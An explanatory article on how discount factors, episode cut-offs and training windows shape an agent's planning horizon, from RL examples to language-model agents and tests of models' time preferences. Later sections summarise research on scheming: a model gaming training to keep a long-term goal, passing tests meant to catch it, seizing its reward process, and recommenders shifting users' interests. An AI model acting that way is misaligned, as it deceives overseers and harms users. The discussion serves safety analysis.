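They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, γ = 0.98 worked best. With moderate sensor noise, some agents with a lower γ did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

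The calculation for merged states gives each hidden state behind an observation a fixed probability, whatever the agent has done before. Suppose a pump controller can't see how many of the last fifty hours it overdrove the pump. The merged problem would contain an average maintenance bill that doesn't depend on the controller's choices, so overdriving would look best at every γ. A short horizon would therefore look sufficient, even though overdriving would still add just as much to the real maintenance bill.

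### Rewards beyond the shortened horizon

Lowering γ reduces variance, the part of the loss caused by chance variation in the data, but adds bias, a loss that remains however much data the agent has. The trade is worthwhile only if the rewards the agent stops counting would rarely have changed its choice.

Lefebvre and Durand build on earlier work showing that the bias is small if actions have little effect on the next state, as when a recommendation system's choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's outcome. The bias is also small if every state is about equally valuable, because it then hardly matters where an action leads.

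The random problems that Jiang and colleagues used suit a short planning horizon. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so the effect of one choice fades within a few steps. But the penalty for overdriving the pump arrives fifty hours later at full size. At γ = 0.65, the upper end of the best values in their experiments, that penalty would count for less than a hundred-millionth of a unit. The controller would therefore overdrive the pump every hour, even if the shorter horizon reduced its random errors.

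Cross-validation would reveal this only if the records linked overdriving to the later bill, because it scores each policy in a model built from the same kind of records.

A distant reward doesn't always require a high γ. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, with a reward only at the end. In the largest maze it scored 45.7 with γ = 0.98 and 37.8 with γ = 0.99. Discounting shrinks the value of every route to the goal, but the shortest route still has the highest value. Discounting can reverse the choice in the pump problem because the agent has to weigh an immediate gain against a distant loss.

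### Lengthening the horizon as data accumulate

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that keeps learning should gradually raise its guidance discount factor. Amit and colleagues trace this practice to 1997 work by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch, and note that OpenAI used a similar schedule for the system that played the video game Dota 2 in 2018.

*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) compared schedules for the discount factor γ on a series of 15 related random problems. The agent had only five samples of each action in each state per problem, but it could combine them with what it had learned from earlier problems. The best γ rose from below 0.5 in the first problems to above 0.7 in later ones. When the problems had little in common, it stayed at about 0.5.

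One schedule, which they adapted from work by Dong and colleagues in 2021, sets

γ = 1 − 1/T^(1/5),

where T measures the amount of useful data so far. The horizon 1/(1−γ) is then the fifth root of T, so doubling it takes 32 times as much data. It reaches 10 steps at T = 100,000 and 100 steps at T = 10 billion. A pump controller needs γ above about 0.963 to take account of the bill, which this schedule reaches only when T is about 14 million.

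The other schedule uses the researchers' own bound on the planning loss. They calculate a number C that falls as the model becomes more certain. When C is 1 or more, they set γ to a starting value between 0.25 and 0.5. When C is at least one-half but less than 1, they add (1−C)/(1+C) to that starting value. When C is below one-half, they set γ to 1, although the formula they minimise would still give (1−C)/(1+C), which rises smoothly as C falls.

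Both schedules gave a lower average loss than planning with the task's own γ of 0.99. The schedule based on the fifth root overtook the best fixed γ as the agent worked through more problems. The schedule based on the bound also beat the best fixed γ and came close to choosing the best γ for each problem with hindsight. However, this second schedule depends on a starting value that the designer must choose, and the researchers took their range of starting values from the best values in the same kind of problem.

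In these experiments, a simulator supplied the same number of samples for every action in every state, so a low γ early on couldn't affect which data the agent received. An agent that gathers its own data may spend the early, low-γ period collecting nearby rewards. By the time γ is raised, it could have plenty of data but little of it from the states that lead to larger, more distant rewards.

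## What does the training window teach an agent to take into account?

An agent that learns from its own experience can have a short horizon even if its discount factor is close to 1. Training makes an action more likely when good outcomes follow it and less likely when bad ones do, but it counts only the outcomes within the training window.

### How training credits an action

REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, adds up the rewards from the time of an action to the end of the episode and adjusts the action's probability in proportion to the total. The length of the episode therefore limits the window. Suppose the pump controller trains in undiscounted 60-hour episodes. If it overdrives the pump in any of the first ten hours, the resulting penalty comes before the episode ends, so training counts a net loss of 17 units. In the other fifty hours, training counts only the gain of 3. A controller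 that can't observe the time learns one rule for all hours. The ten losses total 170 units and the fifty gains total 150, so it learns not to overdrive. In episodes of 58 hours or fewer, the gains exceed the losses, and it learns to overdrive all the time.

A longer window also makes learning noisier. If hourly earnings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, a 60-hour total has a standard deviation of about 39, more than twice the 17 units at stake, so the controller needs many episodes to detect the difference.

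Multi-step returns reduce this noise by adding up only the next n rewards and an estimate of everything after them. The formula is the same as for a rollout with a terminal value, except that the rewards come from real experience. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) combines returns of every length, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The method first calculates how far each step's result differs from what the value estimates predicted:

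δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

It then estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state, as

δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

A surprise k steps later has a weight of (γλ)^k, so a low λ can hide a distant outcome, as a low γ can. The table shows the estimated advantage of overdriving the pump for one hour when γ = 1 and the controller otherwise runs at normal speed.

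| λ | Value estimates omit the bill | Value estimates include the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.9 | −17 |
| 0.95 | +1.5 | −17 |
| 0.99 | −9.1 | −17 |
| 1 | −17 | −17 |

If the value estimates omit the bill, it arrives unexpectedly fifty hours after the controller overdrives the pump, and λ determines how much of it counts against the hour of overdriving. If the estimates include the bill, the estimated value falls by 20 units as soon as the controller overdrives the pump, so λ makes no difference.

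Value estimates usually improve during training, so a low λ may only delay learning. But if the value function's inputs don't show in which hours the controller overdrove the pump, its estimates will never link the bill to those hours. The 2015 paper warns that this kind of bias can leave the agent with a poor policy no matter how long it trains.

A different window applies to agents with memory. A recurrent neural network carries information from one step to the next, and engineers train it by tracing each error back through the earlier steps. To save computation, they often stop after a fixed number of steps, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. If they stop after 20 steps, training can't directly teach the network to remember an event whose consequences appear more than 20 steps later, such as running a machine too hard for an hour.

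### Endings and cut-offs

An episode may stop because the task is over, as when a robot falls, or because the training program reaches a time limit and resets the simulation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that confusing the two can change what an agent learns.

When an episode truly ends, there are no more rewards, so the correct target for the last step is the last reward. When an episode is cut off, the task would have continued, so the target should be the last reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues call adding this estimate at a cut-off partial-episode bootstrapping.

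Suppose an agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 1 per step, or move to state B and then to state C, where it receives 3 per step forever. Neither move gives a reward. The task has no end, and γ is 0.9. Training starts episodes in different states and cuts them off after two steps. For simplicity, suppose half the records for each state come from the last step of an episode, and the agent can't observe how many steps remain.

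If training treats the cut-off as an ending, half the updates for state C have a target of 3 and the other half have a target of 3 + 0.9V(C). The estimate settles where it equals the average of the two, V(C) = 3 + 0.45V(C), which gives about 5.5. With bootstrapping, every update has a target of 3 + 0.9V(C), and the estimate settles at 30.

| How training treats the cut-off | Value of C | Value of B | Moving from A to B | Staying in A | Choice |
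|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an ending | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | Stay |
| With bootstrapping | 30 | 27 | 24.3 | 10 | Move |

The mistake has the same effect as halving γ, because the agent learns from records in which half of all steps are followed by no further reward. The effect is weaker in longer episodes. If one record in fifty comes from a cut-off, a discount factor of 0.99 effectively becomes about 0.97, and the horizon 1/(1−γ) falls from 100 steps to 34.

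Bootstrapping works only if the agent has learned the value of the state where the episode stops. If every episode started in A, the agent could reach C only at the cut-off, so it would never collect a reward there and its estimate for C would stay at the initial guess. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. The researchers trained agents on 50-step episodes, usually long enough for a single target, and tested them over 1,000 steps. The agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one that treated the cut-offs as endings.

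When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating it as an ending and telling the agent how much time remains. In one of their examples, an agent can either wait and receive no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this policy, so the best it can do is never jump.

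The hopping robot behaved similarly when it could observe the time left in a 300-step task. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. This policy is the best one for a 300-step task but would work badly for a robot that has to keep moving.

### The incentivized episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. Consequences after that period have had no causal influence on the updates to the model.

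The total length of training sets an upper limit on the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July 2023. No update during the run could depend on what an action caused more than six months later, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months. It may be much shorter. Even if the training procedure linked every action to all later outcomes, the consequences of an action taken on 1 June could affect training for only a month.

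Designers usually use "episode" to mean a unit that seems natural, such as a game of chess or a user's conversation with a chatbot. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* and warns that it may differ from the incentivized episode. In his example, an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Calling each day an episode doesn't determine whether training will teach the agent to give.

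Carlsmith's understanding is that simple policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE won't teach an agent to give up 1 unit of reward today in order to receive 10 tomorrow. An agent that received 10 units from the day before chooses between a total of 10 and a total of 11, and an agent that received nothing chooses between 0 and 1. Taking the unit is better by 1 in both cases, and the update never credits tomorrow's reward to today's decision to give up the unit.

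*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested several training methods on a similar game, in which the agent could cooperate or defect at each step. Defecting earned 0.5 more in the current step but reduced the next step's reward by 1. The researchers set γ to 0, so an agent with the intended one-step window should defect.

REINFORCE alone almost always produced agents that defected. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often produced cooperation when the population was large, even though γ was still 0 and the rewards hadn't changed. Agents that cooperate leave themselves better rewards for later steps, so they are less likely to be replaced.

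Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no second layer. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimated value for cooperating could therefore be as high as for defecting, even though γ = 0 excluded future rewards from the update.

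As a remedy, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the simple tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased the shift in users' interests. A designer therefore can't infer the incentivized episode from γ alone, and Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely and testing it.

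Carlsmith's definition covers only consequences that have happened before an update. Training can also respond to predicted consequences, as when a supervisor rewards an employee-like AI system today for a decision that should raise a company's profit in five years. Bootstrapping uses predictions too. When the hopping robot's episode stopped after 200 steps, the update could still depend on the estimated value of its final state, though not on anything the robot would have done later. On a strict reading of the definition, the robot's incentivized episode is at most 200 steps, although training favoured movements that would keep it upright for much longer.

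The incentivized episode describes the pressure that training applies. Whether an agent can nevertheless come to pursue goals beyond it is a separate question.

### Training windows for language-model agents

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A language-model agent works in *turns*. In each turn, it writes a response, such as a command or a web search, and reads the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives a typical length of 10 to more than 100 turns per episode, often with 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in total. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The only reward usually comes at the end, when a test shows whether the task succeeded.

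A designer has to decide what counts as one step, because γ applies once per step. The table shows how much weight the first action's update gives to a final reward in an episode of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

| γ | One step per turn | One step per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 53% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 94% | practically 0 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes γ = 1 as common in language-model training, because a lower value would penalise long answers. The parameter λ alone then controls the trade-off between noise and bias. When each token is a step and λ = 0.99, a prediction error 1,000 tokens later has a weight of 0.004%, so information about the result reaches an early token almost entirely through value estimates.

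*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes three choices for what counts as one action. If each token is an action, successful methods generally use a single final reward and γ = 1. If each response is an action, the designer can reward individual turns and choose any γ up to 1. If the whole interaction is one action, γ is effectively fixed at 1 and only the total reward matters.

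Many researchers treat the whole interaction as one action so that they can use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt has −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The window therefore covers the whole episode, but the update can't distinguish a mistake in turn 3 from dozens of sensible actions after it. Over many attempts, mistakes should still appear more often in failures than in successes, but detecting the difference takes more data.

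In Liu and colleagues' tests, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn problems but poorly on multi-turn games that gave rewards along the way. Their method, a version of REINFORCE, scores each turn by the discounted rewards that follow it. It matched or beat GRPO in all eight environments they compared.

Other methods use value estimates to divide the final reward among the turns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) gives each intermediate turn an advantage of γV_{n+1} − V_n, where V_n is the estimated value before turn n, and gives the last turn the final reward minus V_N. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent's estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first turn and 0.3 after the second, and it succeeds in the third, earning a reward of 1. The three turns get +0.2, −0.4 and +0.7, which add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the initial estimate. The second turn gets a negative score even though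 the attempt succeeded, which couldn't happen with GRPO. But if the value estimates are poor, the credit goes to the wrong turns.

*VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens. It gives each response a turn-level advantage, then adjusts the advantages of individual tokens around their average within that response. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) instead discounts later rewards turn by turn, and reports that the choice of the discount factor γ is crucial to the result.

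### When the cap replaces the discount factor

With γ = 1, a cap on the episode's length keeps the return finite and replaces the discount factor as the limit on the agent's horizon. As Pardo and colleagues point out, the agent's objective then stops at the time limit. It counts every reward before the cap in full and leaves out later rewards unless training bootstraps from the last state.

A discount factor gives a reward ten turns away the same weight throughout an episode, whereas a cap on turns excludes more of an action's later consequences as the end approaches. Suppose a coding agent trains with a cap of 100 turns. If it takes a shortcut in turn 20 that causes a failure ten turns later, the failure can lower its reward. If it takes the same shortcut in turn 95, the episode ends before the failure occurs, so training penalises the shortcut only if the final test happens to detect the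 problem.

Without discounting, the agent also has no reason to finish early, as long as it finishes before the cap. Liu and colleagues showed this with a game in which a model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. When γ = 1, success on the sixth guess has the same value at the start as success on the twelfth, but when γ = 0.9 the values are 0.59 and 0.31. Lower discount factors led a small model to use fewer turns and approach the best strategy, which is to halve the remaining range each time. Liu and colleagues note that researchers using GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient.

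Language-model training can also confuse endings with cut-offs. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics problems with responses capped at about 8,000 tokens. At first, the cap cut off about 40% of them. An unfinished response has no answer to check, so it received a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, and training made its tokens less likely even if the reasoning was sound. Much of the early improvement came from fewer unfinished responses, and accuracy on finished ones began to rise only after about 100 training steps. The developers tried leaving unfinished responses out of the calculation, and in one version of this, accuracy on finished responses kept rising.

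Leaving an unfinished response out of training avoids penalising it, but the model also learns nothing from it. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) extends advantage estimation to partly written responses, so training can update the model before a response is complete. These updates depend on how accurately the value function scores unfinished reasoning.

How much a cap distorts training depends on what lies beyond it. *ReAPO* (2026) studies models that retry a problem until they succeed, and trains them to fail fewer times on average. A cap of K attempts leaves out any failures after the K-th. If every attempt has at least a probability q of succeeding, the expected number of omitted failures is at most (1−q)^(K+1)/q. With q = 0.2, the model fails at most four times on average, and a cap of 8 attempts omits at most 0.67 of those failures. A cap of 32 omits at most 0.003, because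 long runs of failures are rare. In the pump example, by contrast, the bill for each overdriven hour arrives fifty hours later, so a cap of 49 hours is no better than a cap of 10.

### Distant goals give less information about the next action

Lengthening the window has a drawback besides the extra computation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, found that a single final reward or pass mark becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by adding feedback on individual steps.

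*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) identifies a related problem in agents that learn to reach any goal they are given. These agents often learn from recordings made without a particular goal in mind. In training, the agent is given a later state from a recording as its goal and learns which action the recording shows on the way there. The training window here is the distance between that action and the goal.

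Suppose a robot's recordings show it putting three cubes in their places in a random order. If the goal is the state after one cube has moved, the goal shows which cube the robot should pick up first. If the goal is the state after two have moved, it narrows the choice to those two. If the goal is the finished arrangement, all six orders lead to it, so it gives no information about the first action. The information about the first action falls from 1.58 bits to 0.58 to 0 across the three goals.

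Zhou and colleagues prove that if the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state, the mutual information between action and goal given that state never increases as the goal gets more distant. It falls whenever different first actions lead to different nearby states but the paths later merge. This happens when a task's steps can be done in several valid orders, or when the recorded agent made mistakes and then corrected them.

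An agent trained on distant goals might therefore learn to pay little attention to goals in general. To test this separately from the difficulty of long tasks, the researchers used a planner with full knowledge of the task to give each trained agent a series of nearby goals. The tasks and the distance to each of these goals stayed the same, and only the distance to the goals used in training varied.

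Agents that learned by copying recorded actions got much worse at reaching even nearby goals as the training distance grew. Agents that also learned values were more robust, because value estimates give them additional information about which action suits a goal. With sparse rewards and γ below 1, these estimates also become less informative for distant goals, because a single action changes their value less. When the researchers replaced some training goals with unrelated states, every method did worse, which supports their explanation that performance falls because the training goals carry too little information about which action to take.

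The effect doesn't mean that training should exclude distant goals, since agents sometimes still performed well when training included them but used nearby goals more often. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second agent on nearby goals only and used it to teach the long-distance agent. The teacher showed which action to take and how strongly that action should depend on each part of the current state. Adding this second kind of guidance to an existing method raised the success rate from 40% to 57% on a task with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but it required substantially more computation. All the tests used simulated movement and manipulation tasks, so they don't measure how strong the effect is in language-model agents.

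## Can an agent trained on short windows come to act for the longer term?

A short training window may produce a short-sighted agent, but it doesn't guarantee one. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes *myopic training*, which never rewards an agent for anything beyond a short span, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent gives no weight to anything beyond that span. According to the essay, nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

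An agent's horizon can differ from its training window because several objectives can lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose one pump controller aims for the highest earnings over the next 24 hours and another for the highest earnings over the pump's whole life, and training rewards both on 24-hour totals. If the training pump has no overdrive setting, both controllers run it at normal speed and earn the same, so training favours neither. If the pump does have the setting, the long-term controller doesn't use it and earns 3 units an hour less than the other, so training pushes it towards the short-term aim.

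An agent can also act for the longer term even if it gives the future no weight. In the essay's example, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 now but lowers the next episode's reward by 10. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But suppose the agent believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it expects that its predecessor pressed too, which makes its total for this episode −9. If it refrains, it expects a total of 0. It therefore refrains, although its choice can't change what its predecessor did.

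Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect. If only agents past step 1,000 receive a penalty of 10 for pressing the button, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step will refrain for its own immediate benefit. An agent might also have the goal of not pressing the button, which it can satisfy immediately. So an agent that gives up an immediate reward doesn't necessarily value later ones.

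### Why training should favour short-term agents

Training punishes an agent for ignoring consequences within a certain period, which *Scheming AIs* calls the incentivized episode. The paper gives two reasons to expect that an agent's goals won't extend beyond this period. First, no update directly rewards attention to anything later. Second, updates punish such attention whenever it reduces reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets a low score, even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely. Thinking about distant consequences can also waste effort that would have earned reward sooner.

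Designers can add to this pressure by testing for long-term goals. If they suspect that a model trained to collect gold coins has the goal of getting as many as possible over all time, they can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it not to accept.

This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand may take the coins now so that training doesn't change its long-term goal, and could then pass the test because it cares about the future. Carlsmith also considers whether training itself might create a long-term goal. If a model has a slightly wrong short-term goal, extending that goal beyond the episode could give the model a motive to behave well in training, which would raise its reward.

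The pressure also depends on how strictly training removes behaviour that earns slightly less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith calls the leeway for such behaviour "slack". With a lot of slack, a long-term goal can survive even if it sometimes lowers the agent's reward.

### When a second layer of selection looks further ahead

The best experimental evidence that a supposedly myopic learner can act for the future comes from Krueger and colleagues. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner doesn't act on that incentive. They studied incentives for a learner to change its own future inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by learning what its readers like or by making them easier to predict.

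Their cooperation game, in which defecting gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step, had a counterpart without rewards. A predictor guesses two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A guess of 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number from 1 to 1.25, so the worse guess lowers the total expected loss over two steps if it removes more than 0.25 of variance from the first number.

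Ordinary training almost never produced this sacrifice, but population-based training with a large population often did, as in the cooperation game. Replacing the worst learners more frequently also made the sacrifice more common. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to make the sacrifice for its own future benefit, and replacement then copies that learner's parameters to others.

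One explanation is that the outer layer optimizes over a longer horizon than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues compared learners by their performance on the last step of an interval, and a learner that had cooperated earlier in the interval reached that step in a better position. But cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. They suggest that selection in that case relied on the same correlation as their Q-learning runs, which had no outer layer. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its present reward.

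To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer layer that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval. With this change, the agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates is then less likely to rank among the best, because a rival gets the benefit. The remedy worked less well with ten learners and replacement at every step, when up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

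Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site on which readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and came back more often if they liked that topic. They compared 20 runs with population-based training against 20 without. Population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused more change than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the problem. Context swapping didn't help in this simulation.

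The researchers built these environments so that an agent would benefit from changing its future inputs, and the experiments don't show how often that happens elsewhere. Carlsmith expects outer layers to exert much weaker pressure than the updates within an episode, especially when the selection is informal, such as when researchers keep the algorithms that work best.

### Goals that have no end date

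A long-term goal can also arise without pressure towards it. "Collect gold coins" is in one sense a simpler goal than "collect gold coins for the next ten minutes", because it doesn't need a time limit. If both earn the same reward and training tends to find simple solutions, training may produce the goal without a limit. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, although some people care about those effects. He doesn't treat the comparison as a forecast, since many people who reflect carefully on their goals still choose short-term ones.

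An agent may also fail to detect where its episode ends. In the usual set-up, the discount factor γ applies to each step within an episode, and rewards after the boundary don't count. If γ is 0.99 and ten steps remain, an agent that discounts as if the episode had no end places 90% of its total weight on steps after the boundary. Training corrects this only if the agent can detect that the end is near and has a chance to trade reward before the boundary for reward after it.

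Some training methods deliberately carry an agent past the boundary, as bootstrapping did for the hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes.

For a language model, the episode boundary may not correspond to a length of time. Carlsmith notes that a model may learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, or a certain number of tokens, without learning how many minutes or days that takes. If a user waits a week before replying, the same number of clicks or tokens spans an extra week. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

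Language models can also learn long-term behaviour from their training text, much of it written by people who plan ahead. To predict the next word of a company's five-year plan, a model has to reproduce reasoning about the next five years, even though training scores each word immediately. An agent built on that model can produce far-sighted plans without any reward for distant results, and perhaps without any goal of its own.

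Even when a language model is scored on one word at a time, training adjusts the calculations it makes at each word to help predict later words as well as the next one. This happens because, in a transformer, the standard design for language models, those calculations also feed into the later predictions.

### Longer episodes and long-term goals by design

Companies often want agents that can manage long projects, so they have a reason to train for long horizons. Carlsmith considers two ways to do this.

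In one, training uses long episodes, such as a month. The basic argument against longer-term goals still applies, because no training run can penalize a model for ignoring the year five trillion, and a model that gives up reward this month for that year's sake will score worse. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. The model gets more practice at predicting and reasoning about distant consequences, and these habits could support a longer-term goal. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely than one trained on five minutes to end up caring about the indefinite future. He admits he can't justify this intuition and doubts that an appeal to simplicity would help, since "five minutes" isn't clearly a simpler limit than "a month".

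Training on month-long episodes can also be dangerous even if the model has no longer-term goal. A model that optimizes only for the month's reward has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if this would increase its reward before the month ends.

The other way is to use short episodes to produce an agent with long-term goals. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each training example. It can instead have supervisors judge each day's decisions by the profit they expect to result. The agent might learn to impress the supervisors instead, but if it learns to pursue profit, the company has deliberately created a goal that outlasts the episode.

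Such an agent may have little reason to deceive anyone. If supervisors judge well and the agent can't manipulate them, honestly pursuing profit already earns close to the highest reward. Carlsmith accepts this but still sees a risk, because rewards based on predicted results separate agents with different goals less well than rewards based on actual results. A supervisor may correctly expect a decision to be profitable in three years but fail to foresee the harm it will do to others. Training would then reward an agent that ignores such harm as much as one that avoids it, whereas a reward based on the actual outcome could be lower for the agent that ignores it.

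Developers might avoid both methods by building agents from language models that they haven't trained directly on the long-term task. The user's instructions would then supply the long-term goal. Carlsmith expects these agents to pose some of the same risks, although they don't meet his definition of a schemer, a model that seeks reward in training in order to gain power later.

### Measured time preferences of language models

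*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. It uses a standard 27-question test of choices about money and fits a hyperbolic discount curve, whose steepness per day is k. For people, k was about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value in about 77 days. For the models, k was below 0.005, so losing half takes more than 200 days.

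*Artificial Finance* (2025) likewise places seven models towards the patient end of a ranking that includes people from 53 countries. But for four of them, the fitted discount factor was above 1. Taken literally, a factor above 1 means that $100 next year is worth more to the model than $100 today, which makes little economic sense.

Other results suggest that a single discount rate describes the models poorly. A consistent chooser should be more willing to wait when the later reward is larger or the delay is shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

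The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model chooses later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's choices under prompts that encouraged a focus on the present or the future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models built for reasoning, chose later rewards under the future-focused prompts. They only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for.

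*EconEvals* (2025) describes a test that separates a model's default choices from its ability to apply a given preference. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers then fit the interest rate that best matches its answers and score how consistent those answers are. In a second version, the prompt states the user's interest rate. At 5%, compounded continuously, the model should wait a year for anything above $105.13. If a model gets these choices right but is very patient by default, its patience isn't a calculation error.

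Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and varied the date by which the money had to arrive. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the later reward. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

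These answers are weak evidence of what a model would act to bring about. The money is hypothetical, the model is sometimes choosing for someone else, and it gives up nothing by recommending patience. A model with no concern for the future could still advise a user to wait ten years, because it learned to give that kind of answer. The tests also compare models that are already trained, so they can't show whether a longer training window would have changed the answers.

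Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a preference for short-term or long-term options from Qwen3-4B's internal activity with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern to that activity raised the odds that the model would complete a sentence with the long-term option by a factor of about 3.4, although a slightly stronger pattern degraded its writing. So the model contains a signal about time that can change its choices, but its choices still failed to account for explicit deadlines about half the time. These results come from one small model and mostly from one kind of financial choice.

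### Shortening the task in CEO-Bench

Simulations in which an agent's choices have consequences give a different kind of evidence. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a language-model agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, and many of these decisions pay off only weeks later. The agent's score is the cash left at the end.

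The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. A set of fixed rules with no language model earned $15.8 million.

To test whether agents fail because 500 days is too far ahead to plan, Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model they evaluated finished above $1 million. They conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But the shorter period also leaves less time for spending on customers and research to pay back, so the test doesn't isolate planning ability.

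The results don't show how far ahead the agents care about consequences, because poor forecasting could produce the same losses as a short horizon. When the researchers asked for cash forecasts four weeks ahead, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller early errors than three models that went bankrupt. The software around the model also affects performance. At the start of each simulated week, the standard software cleared the agent's history and kept only its instructions and a file of its notes. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in commercial coding tools instead, the agents took far fewer actions per day and did worse.

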